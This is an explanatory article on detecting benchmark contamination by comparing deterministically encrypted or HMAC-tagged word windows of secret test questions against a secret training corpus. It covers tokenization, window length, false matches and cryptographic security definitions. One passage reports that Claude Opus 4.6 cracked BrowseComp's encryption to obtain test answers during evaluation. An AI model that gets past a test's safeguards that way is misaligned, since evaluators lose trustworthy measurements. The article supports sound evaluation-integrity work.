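# Testing training data for secret benchmark questions with deterministic encryption

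## Why a secret benchmark is hard to check against secret training data

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions that researchers use to measure what an AI model can do. The score is meaningful only if the model has not seen the questions before, but the lab that builds the model trains it on a corpus that can run to trillions of words and may include them. Some benchmark owners therefore keep their questions secret. Secrecy protects the test, but it makes it hard to check whether any of the questions reached the training corpus anyway. The owner cannot send the questions to the lab without exposing them to the company being tested, and the lab will not open its corpus to the owner. One proposed solution is for both sides to encrypt their text so that identical passages produce identical codes, and then compare only the codes.

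*Contamination* is the presence of test items, or text derived from them, in a model's training data. An item is one question, with its answer if it has one. The owner of a held-out benchmark keeps its items out of public view, mainly to prevent contamination. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares a contaminated model to a student who has peeked at the exam paper. The student's perfect score may be real, but it no longer measures what the student knows.

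Training on benchmark questions can make a weaker model outscore a stronger one. Suppose a benchmark has 500 questions, and model A can solve 60% of questions of that kind without having seen them, while model B can solve 65%. If A's training text included 100 of the benchmark questions with their answers, A may get all 100 right from memory, plus 60% of the other 400, which makes 340 out of 500, or 68%. B, with clean training data, gets 325, or 65%. A reader who sees only these scores would pick A, the weaker model, and couldn't tell that memorized answers had raised its score.

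Sometimes a model visibly recalls an answer instead of working it out. In its system card (the technical report that accompanies a release) for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic printed the model's attempt at a problem from the AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition. The working ended in the fraction 27903/32768, and the problem asked for the numerator plus the denominator, which would be 60,671. The model instead wrote 237, the correct answer, which did not follow from its working. Anthropic searched the training corpus and found rephrased AIME questions, official solutions and model-written answers that remained after it had tried to remove them. The next model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 99.79% on the 2025 AIME, and Anthropic warns in that model's *System Card* (2026) that contamination may have inflated the score. Coding benchmarks have the same problem. According to OpenAI's *Why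 we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, every frontier model the company tested could reproduce, for some tasks, either the original human-written bug fix or exact details of the problem statement.

Questions from public benchmarks are all over the web. A held-out benchmark can leak too, and one likely route is testing, because the owner has to send every question to the lab's servers to score a model that runs only there. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, point out that the provider can log each question it receives, and that a logged question may end up in the next round of training. Jacovi, Caciularu and colleagues (2023), in *Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text*, would apply a strict rule, counting an item as compromised from the first time anyone sends it to such a model unless the provider guarantees to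 keep it out of training. Isaac and colleagues, who work at Google, say that contracts and no-logging arrangements have long kept outsiders' questions confidential. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), an overlapping group, add in *Double Blind Evals* that such arrangements depend on trust and can still fail by accident.

### Why neither side will show its text

The owner's first reason not to share the questions with the lab is to protect the test's value. Good questions are expensive to write, and the owner can no longer rely on a question once the lab has it on file, even if the lab is honest. A file sent for a contamination check can itself cause contamination if someone copies it to the wrong place.

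Some questions are also dangerous to share. Bricman (2023), in *Hashmarks*, considers a benchmark that measures whether a model could help with bioterrorism or cyberwarfare, and argues that publishing its questions with their correct answers would amount to publishing an FAQ on the subject. Sending the file to one lab is less risky than putting it on the web, but it still means more people and servers hold a copy.

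The lab's training corpus is a trade secret. Labs compete partly on what they train on, and they describe it in very general terms. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes the training data as "a proprietary mix" of public internet text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. It also discusses filtering and Anthropic's web crawler. An outsider could not use that description to check whether the corpus contains a particular question.

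The lab also has to consider its legal exposure. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) warns that contamination audits can expose whether a developer trained on copyrighted, private or sensitive text. A search tool that can find an exam question in the corpus can also find a page of a novel. The warning comes from an ethics statement rather than a lab's lawyers, so it is weak evidence of what motivates labs.

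The owner could instead examine the finished model, without access to the corpus. Researchers have built many tests that look for signs that a model was trained on certain text. These tests all depend on an assumption about how models memorize. According to *Benchmark Contamination* (2026), detecting contamination that enters through training requires either that kind of assumption or access to the corpus. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) reports results from two of these tests on models from Google, Alibaba and Meta. Most of the model families triggered an alarm on at least some public benchmarks, and the paper calls the signals "suggestive rather than definitive". Because the companies do not fully disclose their training data, nobody could say which alarms were right. Jacovi and colleagues had already warned that such methods can also miss contamination.

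So a direct comparison of the two texts remains attractive, if there is a way to make it without either side reading the other's.

### The proposed check and its weakness

In cryptography, a *hash* is a short string of fixed length that a public formula computes from a text of any length. The same text always gives the same hash, but changing one letter gives a completely different hash. If the formula is well designed, there is no practical way to recover the text from its hash. Websites use hashes to check passwords. As Bricman explains, the server stores only the hash of the password, hashes what the user types at login, and checks whether the two match.

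Encryption, unlike hashing, can be reversed by anyone who has the *key*, a secret that is in practice a long random number. Encryption combines the key with the text to produce a *ciphertext*, which looks like noise to anyone without the key. A keyed hash is a cross between hashing and encryption. Only someone with the key can compute it, and nobody can reverse it.

Most everyday encryption is *randomized*. It mixes in a new random value each time, so encrypting the same message twice gives two ciphertexts with no visible relation. This keeps repeated messages from revealing information. If a general sends either "attack" or "wait" every morning and each order always has the same ciphertext, a spy soon learns to tell attack days from waiting days without breaking the cipher. *Deterministic* encryption leaves out the random value, so the same text under the same key always gives the same ciphertext.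 This is usually a defect for messages, but it allows two secret collections to be compared by looking for matching ciphertexts.

To run the check, the owner cuts the secret questions into short runs of consecutive words, called windows, and encrypts each one deterministically to produce its *tag*. The lab's corpus goes through the same process under the same key, and someone compares the two lists. A tag on both lists means that the same run of words occurs in the benchmark and the corpus, and nobody has to read either to make the comparison. But because identical windows always get the same tag, anyone who can compute tags for texts of their own choosing (the *key holder*) can also guess at a question and confirm the guess by finding its tags among the secret ones. Doing this with a long list of guesses is a *dictionary attack*, and its success depends on how hard the text is to guess,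 which cryptographers measure as min-entropy. Bricman gives the extreme case of a hashed answer that can only be "yes" or "no", where an attacker needs two tries. A run of words from an exam question is far harder to guess, but exam questions are also full of stock phrases, and the check can't work without a key holder, because somebody has to be able to compute tags for the lab's entire corpus.

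Suppose the benchmark has 500 questions of 60 words each, and a window is 13 words long. *MixtureVitae* (2025), the report on an openly released training corpus, calls this length common for this kind of check. The first window of a question covers words 1 to 13, the second covers words 2 to 14, and the last covers words 48 to 60, so each question yields 48 windows and the whole benchmark yields 24,000. If the lab's corpus is ten trillion words long, it yields nearly ten trillion windows. One complete copy of the benchmark, at 30,000 words, would make up about one word in 330 million of that corpus.

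### The safeguards already in use

Benchmark owners' best-known safeguard is the canary string, a unique, meaningless string of characters. Developers can search for it in text from the web and discard any document that contains it. *BetterBench* (2024), a guide to good practice in benchmark design, recommends placing a canary string in every public file of a benchmark. The practice began in 2022 with BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, and later benchmarks often reused its string so that existing filters would catch them too.

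Canary strings still get into models. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reported in November 2025 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro could reliably output the BIG-bench string, and presented this as a sign that Google had probably trained on a broad set of benchmark data. The follow-up, *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, adds Claude Opus 4.5 and the older models GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the list. Claude Opus 4.5 is an odd case because Anthropic filters on canary strings. A reproduced string proves only that some document containing it got past the filter, or that there was no filter. This is weaker evidence than the first post suggests, because people also paste the string into blog posts about AI evaluation, so a model can learn it from pages that contain no test questions.

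Google apparently does not filter out documents by canary. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* reports, citing Dave Orr, that it chooses to look for benchmark text instead, which the post describes as the weaker method. A commenter who reports direct knowledge of Gemini disagrees, because searching for the questions also catches copies and discussions that carry no canary. The commenter seems right about this, since someone who retypes a question on a forum rarely copies the marker along with it. Doing both, as the commenter would prefer, takes little extra work.

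Anthropic searched Claude Opus 4.5's training data for the text of evaluations. It removed documents that contained five or more exact question-and-answer pairs from an evaluation. For longer tests, it compared runs of 20 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads) and removed any document with more than 40% overlap. These searches still missed some documents with unusual formatting. A more basic problem is that they require the text of the questions, and the owner of a held-out benchmark has refused to give the lab the 500 questions.

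Encryption entered benchmarking for a different purpose, to keep published test data out of web crawls. In 2023, Jacovi and colleagues proposed that owners upload test data in encrypted form, such as a password-protected zip file, and post the key alongside it. They called this encrypting with "a public key", meaning a key that everyone can see, which is unrelated to public-key cryptography. Web crawlers collect plain text and do not enter passwords, so they miss the test, while any researcher can easily open it. The proposal explicitly assumes that everyone involved is sincere. Even its protection against crawling looked weaker in March 2026, when The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption* reported that the model had obtained answers to BrowseComp, a web-research benchmark guarded in this way. The method also cannot show whether an existing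 corpus contains the test questions, and it does not hide them from the lab, which can use the published key.

More recent work hides the questions from the lab during the test. *TRUCE* (2024) proposes scoring models with cryptographic protocols that keep the benchmark private, and Trask and colleagues ran a Google model against confidential questions inside sealed hardware. Both methods prevent the test itself from leaking questions, but they don't search the training corpus for questions that leaked earlier.

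Checks that do search a corpus tend to leave one of the two texts in the open:

- *WirelessMathBench-XL* (2025) comes with a program that indexes the 13-word runs of its 4,027 problems and streams a corpus past them. One workstation got through 12.9 billion runs with about 6 GB of memory, and a lab could run the program on a private corpus without showing it to anyone. The problems, however, are public.
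- *AssetForge* (2026) compared hashes of whole prompts in its training files with those of 600 tasks from a public benchmark and found no match. This is an equality test on coded text, very close to the proposal, but with no secret on the benchmark's side.
- Data Portraits, which *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) describes, turns the arrangement around. The developer publishes a compact fingerprint of the corpus, and outsiders can test whether a given text overlaps with it, 50 characters at a time. The owner's questions could stay at home, but the lab would have to let the world put queries to its training data.

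Bricman's hashmarks are the closest related method for protecting a benchmark. With hashmarks, the questions are public but the answers are published only as hashes, so a developer can check a model's answer without receiving the correct one. This method keeps only the answer key secret, and it tests a model's output instead of a corpus.

The full scheme, which uses deterministic encryption to check a secret benchmark against a secret corpus, is a proposal assembled from known parts. It has no known published deployment. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) documents the need for something like it, listing both preserving the integrity of evaluation data and giving third parties privacy-preserving access to datasets as unsolved problems.

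## Cutting questions and training text into comparable pieces

Changing even one comma produces an unrelated tag, so the encrypted check finds only exact matches and misses everything an ordinary exact-match search would miss. Its results depend heavily on how the two sides clean and cut their text, and they must agree on both before encrypting it.

### From a question to its windows

Take an invented question of 60 words:

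> A lighthouse lamp burns three litres of oil on a winter night, but only two litres on a summer night. The supply boat leaves 400 litres on 1 October, the first night of winter, and never returns. Winter lasts 120 nights. If no oil leaks, how many summer nights can the keeper light the lamp before the tank is empty?

(The winter takes 360 litres, which leaves enough for 20 summer nights.)

The first step is normalization, which removes differences that a reader would ignore. Unicode, the standard for storing characters as numbers, often has several ways to write the same thing. An "é" can be one character or an "e" followed by a separate accent, and digits on a Japanese web page may be extra-wide versions of the usual ones. A standard conversion called NFKC replaces such variants with a single form. *MixtureVitae* applies NFKC and then lowercases the text. NFKC does not convert curly apostrophes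 to straight ones, so punctuation needs a separate rule, and the simplest is to delete it.

The next step is tokenization, which splits the text into units. English can be split into words at the spaces. Chinese has no spaces, so *Beyond Rephrasing* (Tao, Peng et al., 2026), a Tencent report on a corpus of machine-written textbooks, counts each character as half a word. Words are easier to agree on than tokens, which differ between model families. Anthropic compares runs of 20 tokens, so a benchmark owner would need Anthropic's tokenizer to reproduce them.

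Some pipelines, including MixtureVitae's, also drop stop words, which are words such as "a", "the", "on" and "how" that carry little content. Dropping the 22 stop words in the lighthouse question would leave 38 words and 26 windows instead of 48. Each window would then span more of the original sentence, and a copy that swapped "a" for "the" would still match. The running example keeps its stop words.

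Then the program cuts the question into its 48 windows, starting with "a lighthouse lamp burns three litres of oil on a winter night but". The lab's program must move through the corpus one word at a time, because a copied question can begin anywhere on a page. A question with fewer than 13 words yields no windows, so a benchmark with short questions needs a shorter window.

Finally, the owner removes windows whose matches would not be evidence of a leak, such as "Choose the best answer from the options below and explain your reasoning", which appears in thousands of exams. MixtureVitae uses a set of text patterns to filter out exam instructions and formatting debris. It also removes every window that occurs in a benchmark's public training split, the practice questions released for developers to train on. The owner of a secret benchmark has the same problem if it has published sample questions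 or reused public passages. It has to remove these windows before encryption, because the tag of a stock instruction looks like any other tag.

### Whole questions or windows

The owner could instead compute one tag for each whole question. In the running example, the lab would then compute a tag for every 60-word run in its corpus. If the questions varied in length, the lab would need a separate pass for each length. The table shows what each method finds when the corpus contains different versions of the lighthouse question.

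| Version in the corpus | Whole question matches | Windows that match, out of 48 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Word-for-word copy | Yes | 48 |
| "boat" changed to "ship" | No | 35 |
| American spelling, "liters" | No | 22 |
| Paraphrase | No | 0 |

"Boat" is the 23rd word and lies in 13 windows, so changing it breaks only those 13 matches. "Litres" occurs three times in the first half, so changing its spelling breaks 26. Whole-question matching fails in both cases. Window matching can fail too, since changing four words spaced 13 apart would remove every match.

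The paraphrase might read: "In winter a lighthouse gets through 3 l of oil a night, in summer 2 l. It has 400 l when winter begins and gets no more. After 120 winter nights, how long will the rest last?" A model trained on this version and its answer would have a large advantage on the original, even though the two share no run of 13 words.

### Both sides need the same code

Suppose the owner's program deletes punctuation, while the lab's program splits at spaces and leaves punctuation attached to the words. The owner's 12th word is "night" and the lab's is "night" with a comma. Only two of the question's 13-word windows, both in the last sentence, contain no punctuation, so a word-for-word copy in the corpus produces 2 matches instead of 48. With one more comma in the middle of that sentence, there would be no matches.

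An engineer who looked at the two lists would notice the stray commas if the text were readable. Tags hide the error, and the result is the same as for a clean corpus.

Published pipelines differ in these ways. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (Kim, Chung and colleagues, 2026) also uses NFKC and 13-word windows, but it keeps the capital letters and stop words that MixtureVitae removes. If the owner followed one recipe and the lab the other, no window of the lighthouse question would match. MixtureVitae avoids the problem by running the same code on the benchmarks and the corpus, which is easy when one team holds both. Two organizations would have to agree on one version of one program. They could then run it on the same public web page and compare the windows openly before either processes secret text. Mathematics needs particular care, because the same formula can reach a corpus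 as typesetting code, plain text or a garbled mixture.

### How long a window, and how many matches

The window must be long enough that unrelated texts rarely match by accident, but short enough that a lightly edited copy still matches. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) collected the window lengths that labs have disclosed, which range from 10 units for DeepSeek-R1 to 20 for Claude Opus 4.5, with 13 the most common. The use of 13 goes back at least to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's report on GPT-3, which capped the window at 13 words "for performance reasons". Wherever a training document shared a 13-word run with a test set, OpenAI removed the run and a 200-character stretch around it, then discarded any remaining piece shorter than 200 characters. In its later analysis, it called a test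 question "dirty" if any run of words matched. By that standard, several benchmarks overlapped almost completely with the training data, and OpenAI left them out of the report.

*WirelessMathBench-XL* provides a rare measurement of accidental matches. Its problems come from research papers, some of which appeared after the date of the corpus it searched. The corpus can't contain those papers, so any match on their problems comes from common phrasing or related work. With 8-word windows, 64.5% of these problems had at least one match. The share fell to 23.6% at 10 words, 3.1% at 13 and 1.3% at 15. At 3.1%, about 15 questions in a secret benchmark of 500 would be flagged even if none had leaked. The running example's corpus is several hundred times larger, which could produce more accidental matches, though most of the extra text would be on other subjects and less likely to match. *Finetuned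 Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021) similarly noted that its training corpus, almost five times as large as GPT-3's, might produce more false positives.

Quoted passages cause far more false alarms than stock phrases. *GLaM* (2021), the report on a Google model, applied the single-match rule to BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions that each come with a passage to read. It marked 3,013 of 3,270 questions as overlapping with the training data. It marked 6 of 1,767 for Winogrande, a set of short pronoun puzzles with no passages. Kim and colleagues checked their own matches for BoolQ and two other benchmarks and found that they came from shared passages rather than leaked answers.

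The obvious remedy is to require more than one match. MixtureVitae flags a document if it shares at least three different windows with a benchmark and those windows make up at least 0.1% of the document's windows. The second condition can miss questions in long documents. A 100,000-word book could contain the whole lighthouse question and still pass, because the question's 48 windows would be less than 0.05% of the book's.

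An owner cares more about questions than documents, and would count how many of a question's 48 windows appear in the corpus. If the lab supplies one merged list of tags, the owner can't tell whether three matches came from one page or from three unrelated pages, which would be much weaker evidence. A rule based on percentages must also specify whether it counts matching windows or the words inside them. After the change from "boat" to "ship", 73% of the windows still match, but 59 of the 60 words lie inside at least one matching window.

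*FLUX* (Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues, 2026), a report on a corpus of web text, used a third kind of rule, a similarity score from an open-source tool called decon. Of about 62 million documents, it removed 243, which together overlapped with 517 test questions. That rate is hundreds of times lower than the rates for the two largest corpora in the table below.

| Corpus | What flags a document | Flagged | Per million documents |
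| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *MixtureVitae* | Three shared 13-word windows and 0.1% coverage | 0.142% of 346 million | 1,420 |
| DCLM web text, checked by Kim and colleagues | One shared 13-word window | 0.13% of 630 million | 1,300 |
| Textbooks of Tao and colleagues | One shared 13-word window | 579 of 686,000 books | 840 |
| *FLUX* | Similarity score above a threshold | 243 of 62 million | 4 |

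These figures don't rank the corpora by cleanliness, because the teams checked different benchmarks and one benchmark can dominate a total. In MixtureVitae, most of the flagged documents match HumanEval or MBPP, two sets of short programming exercises, with more than 300,000 documents each. Only 17 match ARC, a science quiz. MixtureVitae includes a large amount of public code, and the team attributes the overlap mainly to ordinary snippets that many programmers write. The team then removed every MBPP exercise with at least one match, which cut the test from 500 exercises to 331, and the model's score stayed at 38%. The score should have fallen if the 169 removed exercises had leaked and the model had memorized them.

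A single-match rule is still defensible for cleaning a corpus, where a false alarm means losing one document. Tao and colleagues chose it for that reason, and they call their counts upper bounds on real leakage. The rule is too loose to support an accusation that a lab trained on secret questions. Requiring a long unbroken run of matches would be safer. A run of 20 consecutive windows, for example, means 32 identical words in a row. This stricter rule would still catch the copy with "ship" in it.

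The owner can also remove many accidental matches in advance with the dating trick from *WirelessMathBench-XL*. It would run its windows, on its own machines, against a public corpus older than the questions and discard every window that turns up. Text written before a question existed cannot have copied it. (Window length and the choice of windows also affect how easily an attacker can guess them.)

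### What exact matching misses

*Benchmark Contamination*, the August 2026 taxonomy, sorts contamination into five types. Keeping a benchmark secret prevents only the first. The last column shows the 13-word test applied to each type.

| Type | What has reached the model | Would 13-word windows find it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct | The question itself, in any wording or language | Only if the copy is close to word-for-word |
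| Derivative | The document behind the question | Only where the question quotes it |
| Temporal | How an event turned out, when the question asks for a prediction | No |
| Distributional | Many questions built on the same template | No |
| Acquired | The answer, which the model finds during the test | No, because it need not be in the corpus |

Paraphrases and translations count as direct contamination in this taxonomy, because secrecy would have prevented them. Its example of derivative contamination is a private clinical genomics benchmark with questions written from published case reports. The questions never leaked, but the reports are in ordinary web crawls, so a model can recall the link between a gene and a disease without reasoning about the case. Evaluation reports rarely discuss derivative contamination. In the taxonomy's audit of 38 documents, 11% mentioned it and none reported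 on it fully.

In *WirelessMathBench-XL*, only 5.6% of problems whose source papers were old enough to be in the corpus had a 13-word match, barely more than the 3.1% for problems whose papers were too new. The problems restate the papers' equations in fresh wording, so a model could have been trained on the source papers for nearly all the unmatched problems in the older group without an exact check detecting it.

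It can also be hard to tell whether a match on a quoted passage is a false positive. In BoolQ, the model gets the passage along with the question, so having read it before probably helps only a little. In a test of medical knowledge that supplies no passage, the same overlap could give away the answer. The owner has to decide which case applies to each question, without help from the tags.

Spiesberger and colleagues made the best recent measurement of near-copies. They searched the training data of Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish their corpus, for what they call semantic duplicates. These are texts that pose the same problem as a test question, or teach what is needed to solve it, in different words. They found candidates using embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together, and had another AI model judge them. Every MBPP exercise had at least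 one semantic duplicate, as did 76% of the problems they tested from the programming-contest site CodeForces. When they ran GPT-3's 13-word rule on the confirmed duplicates, it caught 6.09% of the CodeForces ones and 0.10% of the MBPP ones. All the published filters they tried, combined, caught 10.87% and 0.57%, respectively.

Their definition is broad, though. In 63% of the CodeForces pairs and 43% of the MBPP pairs, the two texts describe different problems that the same algorithm solves, and many people would consider learning from such texts to be studying. Restatements, paraphrases and translations, including those between programming languages, make up about 27% of the CodeForces pairs and 30% of the MBPP pairs. MBPP also consists of tasks such as finding the volume of a sphere, which any large collection of code will contain. A secret benchmark of unusual questions should have far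 fewer duplicates, unless the questions themselves leaked.

To measure the harm, the team took 250 murder-mystery puzzles from the MuSR benchmark and generated four near-copies of each of 125 puzzles. They mixed these 500 texts into a training set of 10,000 examples and trained three small open models on it for ten passes. On the other 125 puzzles, which had no near-copies in the training set, the models scored 10 to 11 points higher than the same models trained on clean data. The amount of duplication matched the rate at which the team had found duplicates of MBPP exercises. But they had found no natural duplicates of MuSR puzzles, so real exposure to puzzles like these may be much lower than in the experiment. The effect also varies by benchmark. In a separate experiment, near-copies of logic puzzles from ZebraLogic barely helped, and one set made the model worse.

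If near-copies of some questions also raise scores on others, as the gain on untouched puzzles suggests they might, an owner can't fully correct a model's score by dropping the flagged questions and scoring it on the rest.

Word-for-word leaks still happen. In the same search, Spiesberger and colleagues found at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic's test set copied into one of Olmo 3's training datasets, an error its developers have since fixed. An exact check with 13-word windows would have found those copies easily.

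Adding embeddings would not extend the test to paraphrases, because encryption does not preserve similarity. Two embeddings that differ only in the last decimal place get unrelated tags, as do two sentences that differ by a comma. The owner can widen the search a little by adding its own paraphrases and translations of each question to the list. A Spanish translation might catch a Spanish copy if both translators chose the same 13 words in a row, which is plausible for a short formulaic sentence but unlikely for the lighthouse question. Each added version also adds about 48 windows that can match by accident.

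## How deterministic encryption allows an equality test

Once the owner and the lab have split their text into windows in the same way, they need a function that turns each window into a tag. Equal windows must get equal tags, different windows must almost never get the same tag, and the tag must not reveal the text. Ordinary encryption doesn't meet the first requirement because it is designed to encrypt the same text differently each time.

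### What randomness hides

An encryption scheme has three algorithms. Key generation produces a random key *k*. Encryption uses the key to turn a text *m* into a ciphertext *c* = E(*k*, *m*). Decryption reverses this, so D(*k*, E(*k*, *m*)) = *m*. In a randomized scheme, encryption also takes a fresh random value *r*, so *c* = E(*k*, *m*; *r*).

The standard cipher AES scrambles 16 bytes at a time under a key. In counter mode, a common way to encrypt with AES, the program applies the cipher to *r*, *r* + 1, *r* + 2 and so on to produce a long stream of random-looking bits. It then flips each bit of the text where the stream has a 1. It sends *r* with the result so that anyone with the key can rebuild the stream and flip the bits back. If the program encrypts the 65-character first window of the lighthouse question twice, it uses a different *r*, and therefore a different stream, each time.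 Nobody without the key can tell the two ciphertexts from those of two unrelated 65-character texts.

Cryptographers define this kind of secrecy with a game. An attacker submits pairs of texts of equal length to a machine, which encrypts either the left text of every pair or the right text of every pair, depending on a hidden setting. A scheme is *ind-cpa* secure (indistinguishable under chosen-plaintext attack) if no feasible attacker can work out the setting much better than by guessing. Amanatidis, Boldyreva and O'Neill note in *New Security Models and Provably-Secure Schemes for Basic Query Support in Outsourced Databases* that no deterministic scheme can be ind-cpa secure. An attacker can submit (apple, apple) and then (apple, grape). If the two ciphertexts are equal, the setting is "left".

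The attacker wins this game by testing whether two texts are equal. The check needs the same test, so it needs a scheme that loses this game but reveals nothing else. Fixing *r* at a constant doesn't work. In counter mode, every window would then get the same stream, and anyone who compared two ciphertexts could see which bits of the texts differ. Encrypting each 16-byte block separately would reveal when two windows begin with the same 16 bytes, such as "a lighthouse lam". Amanatidis and colleagues warn against both kinds of shortcut because they leak more than whether two whole texts are equal.

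A better method computes *r* from the text itself. *Deterministic Authenticated-Encryption* (Rogaway and Shrimpton, 2006) introduced one such method, called SIV, and *Synthetic Initialization Vector (SIV) Authenticated Encryption Using the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* (Harkins, 2008) specifies it. SIV uses one half of the key to compute a 128-bit keyed hash of the text, and the other half to encrypt the text in counter mode, starting from that hash. The output is the hash followed by the ciphertext. The same window always gives the same output, while changing one letter gives a new hash and therefore a new stream. According to Harkins, an attacker who sees a repeat learns only that someone encrypted the same text again under the same key.

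### Who can compute a tag

SIV is one of several functions that would work. They differ mainly in who can compute a tag for a text of their choice and who can turn a tag back into text.

| Type of tag | Who can compute it | Who can reverse it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain hash, such as SHA-256 | Anyone | Nobody |
| Public-key deterministic encryption | Anyone with the public key | The private-key holder |
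| Keyed hash, such as HMAC | Secret-key holders | Nobody |
| Secret-key deterministic encryption, such as SIV | Secret-key holders | Secret-key holders |

With public-key encryption, the owner could publish the key that encrypts and keep the key that decrypts, and the lab could then tag its corpus without further help. A plain hash is simpler because it needs no key. But with either method, anyone who obtains the owner's tags can test guesses against them. The plain hash is weaker because an attacker can compute one dictionary and reuse it against every benchmark tagged with the same hash, whereas each public key requires a new dictionary.

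A keyed hash restricts guessing to people who hold the key. The usual choice is HMAC, which Sönmez Turan and Brandão (2024), in *Keyed-Hash Message Authentication Code (HMAC)*, specify in a draft for NIST, the American standards agency. For a key *K*, a text *M* and a hash function H,

HMAC(*K*, *M*) = H((*K*₀ ⊕ opad) ‖ H((*K*₀ ⊕ ipad) ‖ *M*)).

Here *K*₀ is the key, padded with zeros to the size of the hash function's input block, ipad and opad are fixed patterns, ⊕ is bitwise XOR, and ‖ joins strings end to end. The program hashes the key together with the text, then hashes the key together with the result. The second hash is needed because, with SHA-256 and similar functions, someone who knows the hash of a secret text can compute the hash of certain longer texts without knowing the secret. The draft requires a key of at least 128 bits and classifies HMAC as a *pseudorandom function*,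 meaning that nobody without the key can tell its outputs from random strings.

HMAC also takes little computation for short texts, because the program can process the two key blocks once and reuse the results. For the 65-character window, this reduces the runs of SHA-256's inner step from five to three per window, which matters over ten trillion windows.

A keyed hash is enough for matching and is the better choice for this check, although it is not strictly encryption. Encryption also makes it possible to decrypt a matched tag, but the owner can instead keep a private list of which window produced which tag, and the lab can record where in the corpus each of its tags came from. Encryption also needs more storage. A 128-bit tag takes 16 bytes, while the SIV output for a 65-character window takes 81, so a list for the whole corpus would grow from 160 to about 810 terabytes. A more serious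 problem is that anyone who later stole the encryption key could read every encrypted window, whereas a thief with an HMAC key would still have to guess the text.

If someone needs to read the matched passages later, the program can use a method from Amanatidis and colleagues. It computes an HMAC tag under one key and an ordinary randomized ciphertext under another, and stores them side by side. The program compares the tags to find matches, and a holder of the second key can decrypt the matching passages.

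### An earlier use in file storage

Computer scientists had used the same property years earlier to save disk space. *Reclaiming Space from Duplicate Files in a Serverless Distributed File System* (Douceur, Adya and colleagues, 2002) describes a system being built at Microsoft to store encrypted files across a company's desktop computers. Duplicate files took up almost half of the used space on 550 such machines that were measured, but the system could not recognize the duplicates if each user encrypted files under a personal key.

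Their solution, *convergent encryption*, encrypts a file using the file's own hash as the key. For a file *P*, the stored ciphertext is E(H(*P*), *P*). The program then encrypts the hash under the public key of each person allowed to read the file, so that they can recover the hash. Users with the same file produce the same ciphertext without coordinating, and the system keeps one copy. Douceur and colleagues state that the method "deliberately leaks a controlled amount of information", namely whether two files are identical.

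The method uses no shared secret, so anyone can test a guess. Bellare, Keelveedhi and Ristenpart's *Message-Locked Encryption and Secure Deduplication* points out that an attacker who knows a file is one of *s* candidates can identify it in at most about *s* trials. For a standard letter with an unknown four-digit code, that means at most about 10,000 trials. Their *DupLESS* (2013) proposes a remedy in which users obtain their file keys from a key server. Strangers who own the same file have no easy way to agree on a secret, but a benchmark owner and a lab do, since they already have to agree on the code that cuts the text.

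### What a function that anyone can compute still protects

Even a public function gives some protection if the text is hard enough to guess. *Deterministic and Efficiently Searchable Encryption* (Bellare, Boldyreva and O'Neill, 2007) works out how much, with databases as the intended use. A company that stores encrypted records on another firm's server wants the server to find a record quickly, but the searchable schemes with strong privacy proofs had to scan every record for each query. With deterministic encryption, the server can sort the ciphertexts and look them up like any other data. The benchmark check is faster for the same reason, since finding a corpus tag in a sorted list of 24,000 takes about 15 comparisons.

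Every deterministic public-key scheme has two limits. If the text comes from a small set, an attacker can encrypt every member of the set and see which ciphertext matches. An attacker who sees *c* also learns that the hidden text encrypts to *c* under this public key, so no deterministic scheme can hide everything about the text. Bellare and colleagues therefore aim to hide only facts that are unrelated to the public key, such as the answer to a question. They consider this enough in practice because people don't choose their data with a public key in mind.

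They use *min-entropy* to exclude small sets. A text has µ bits of min-entropy if its most likely candidate has probability 2^−µ. A fair coin toss has 1 bit, and a text chosen from a million equally likely candidates has about 20. If there is a 50% chance that a window is one particular stock phrase, its min-entropy is 1 bit, however unpredictable it is otherwise. The probabilities depend on what the attacker knows, so a window has less min-entropy for someone who has read the textbook the question is based on.

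Their security definition, called PRIV, splits the attacker into two programs that cannot communicate. One program, A_m, writes a list of texts **x** and a fact *t* about them, without seeing the public key. The other, A_g, receives the public key and a list of ciphertexts, and outputs a guess *g* at *t*. In the running example, **x** could be the benchmark's 24,000 windows, and *t* the answer to the lighthouse question.

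The definition compares two experiments. In both, A_m produces a list **x**₁ with a fact *t*₁, and A_g wins if *g* = *t*₁. They differ in the ciphertexts that A_g receives:

- Experiment 0 supplies E(pk, **x**₁), the encryption of the list that *t*₁ describes.
- Experiment 1 supplies E(pk, **x**₀), where **x**₀ comes from a separate run of A_m and has no connection with *t*₁.

Experiment 1 measures how often A_g would guess the fact anyway. The attacker's *advantage* is the difference that the right ciphertexts make:

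Adv = Pr[A_g wins experiment 0] − Pr[A_g wins experiment 1].

A scheme is PRIV secure if this advantage is negligible for every efficient attacker whose texts have high min-entropy. A_m must always produce the same number of texts, with the same length and the same equality pattern (which texts are identical), because the definition does not require the scheme to hide these.

A coin toss shows why the definition requires min-entropy. Suppose A_m tosses a coin, writes 0 or 1 as its only text, and sets *t* equal to that text. A_g encrypts 0 and checks whether the result matches the ciphertext. A_g is always right in experiment 0 and right half the time in experiment 1, so its advantage is 1/2 against any deterministic scheme.

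The definition covers whole lists of texts because deterministic encryption that protects one text may not protect several. The texts in a list may also be related, which matters for a benchmark because neighbouring windows share 12 of their 13 words.

### The bound on guessing

Bellare and colleagues then build a scheme that meets the definition. Their *Encrypt-with-Hash* starts with any randomized public-key scheme and replaces the random value with a hash of the public key and the text:

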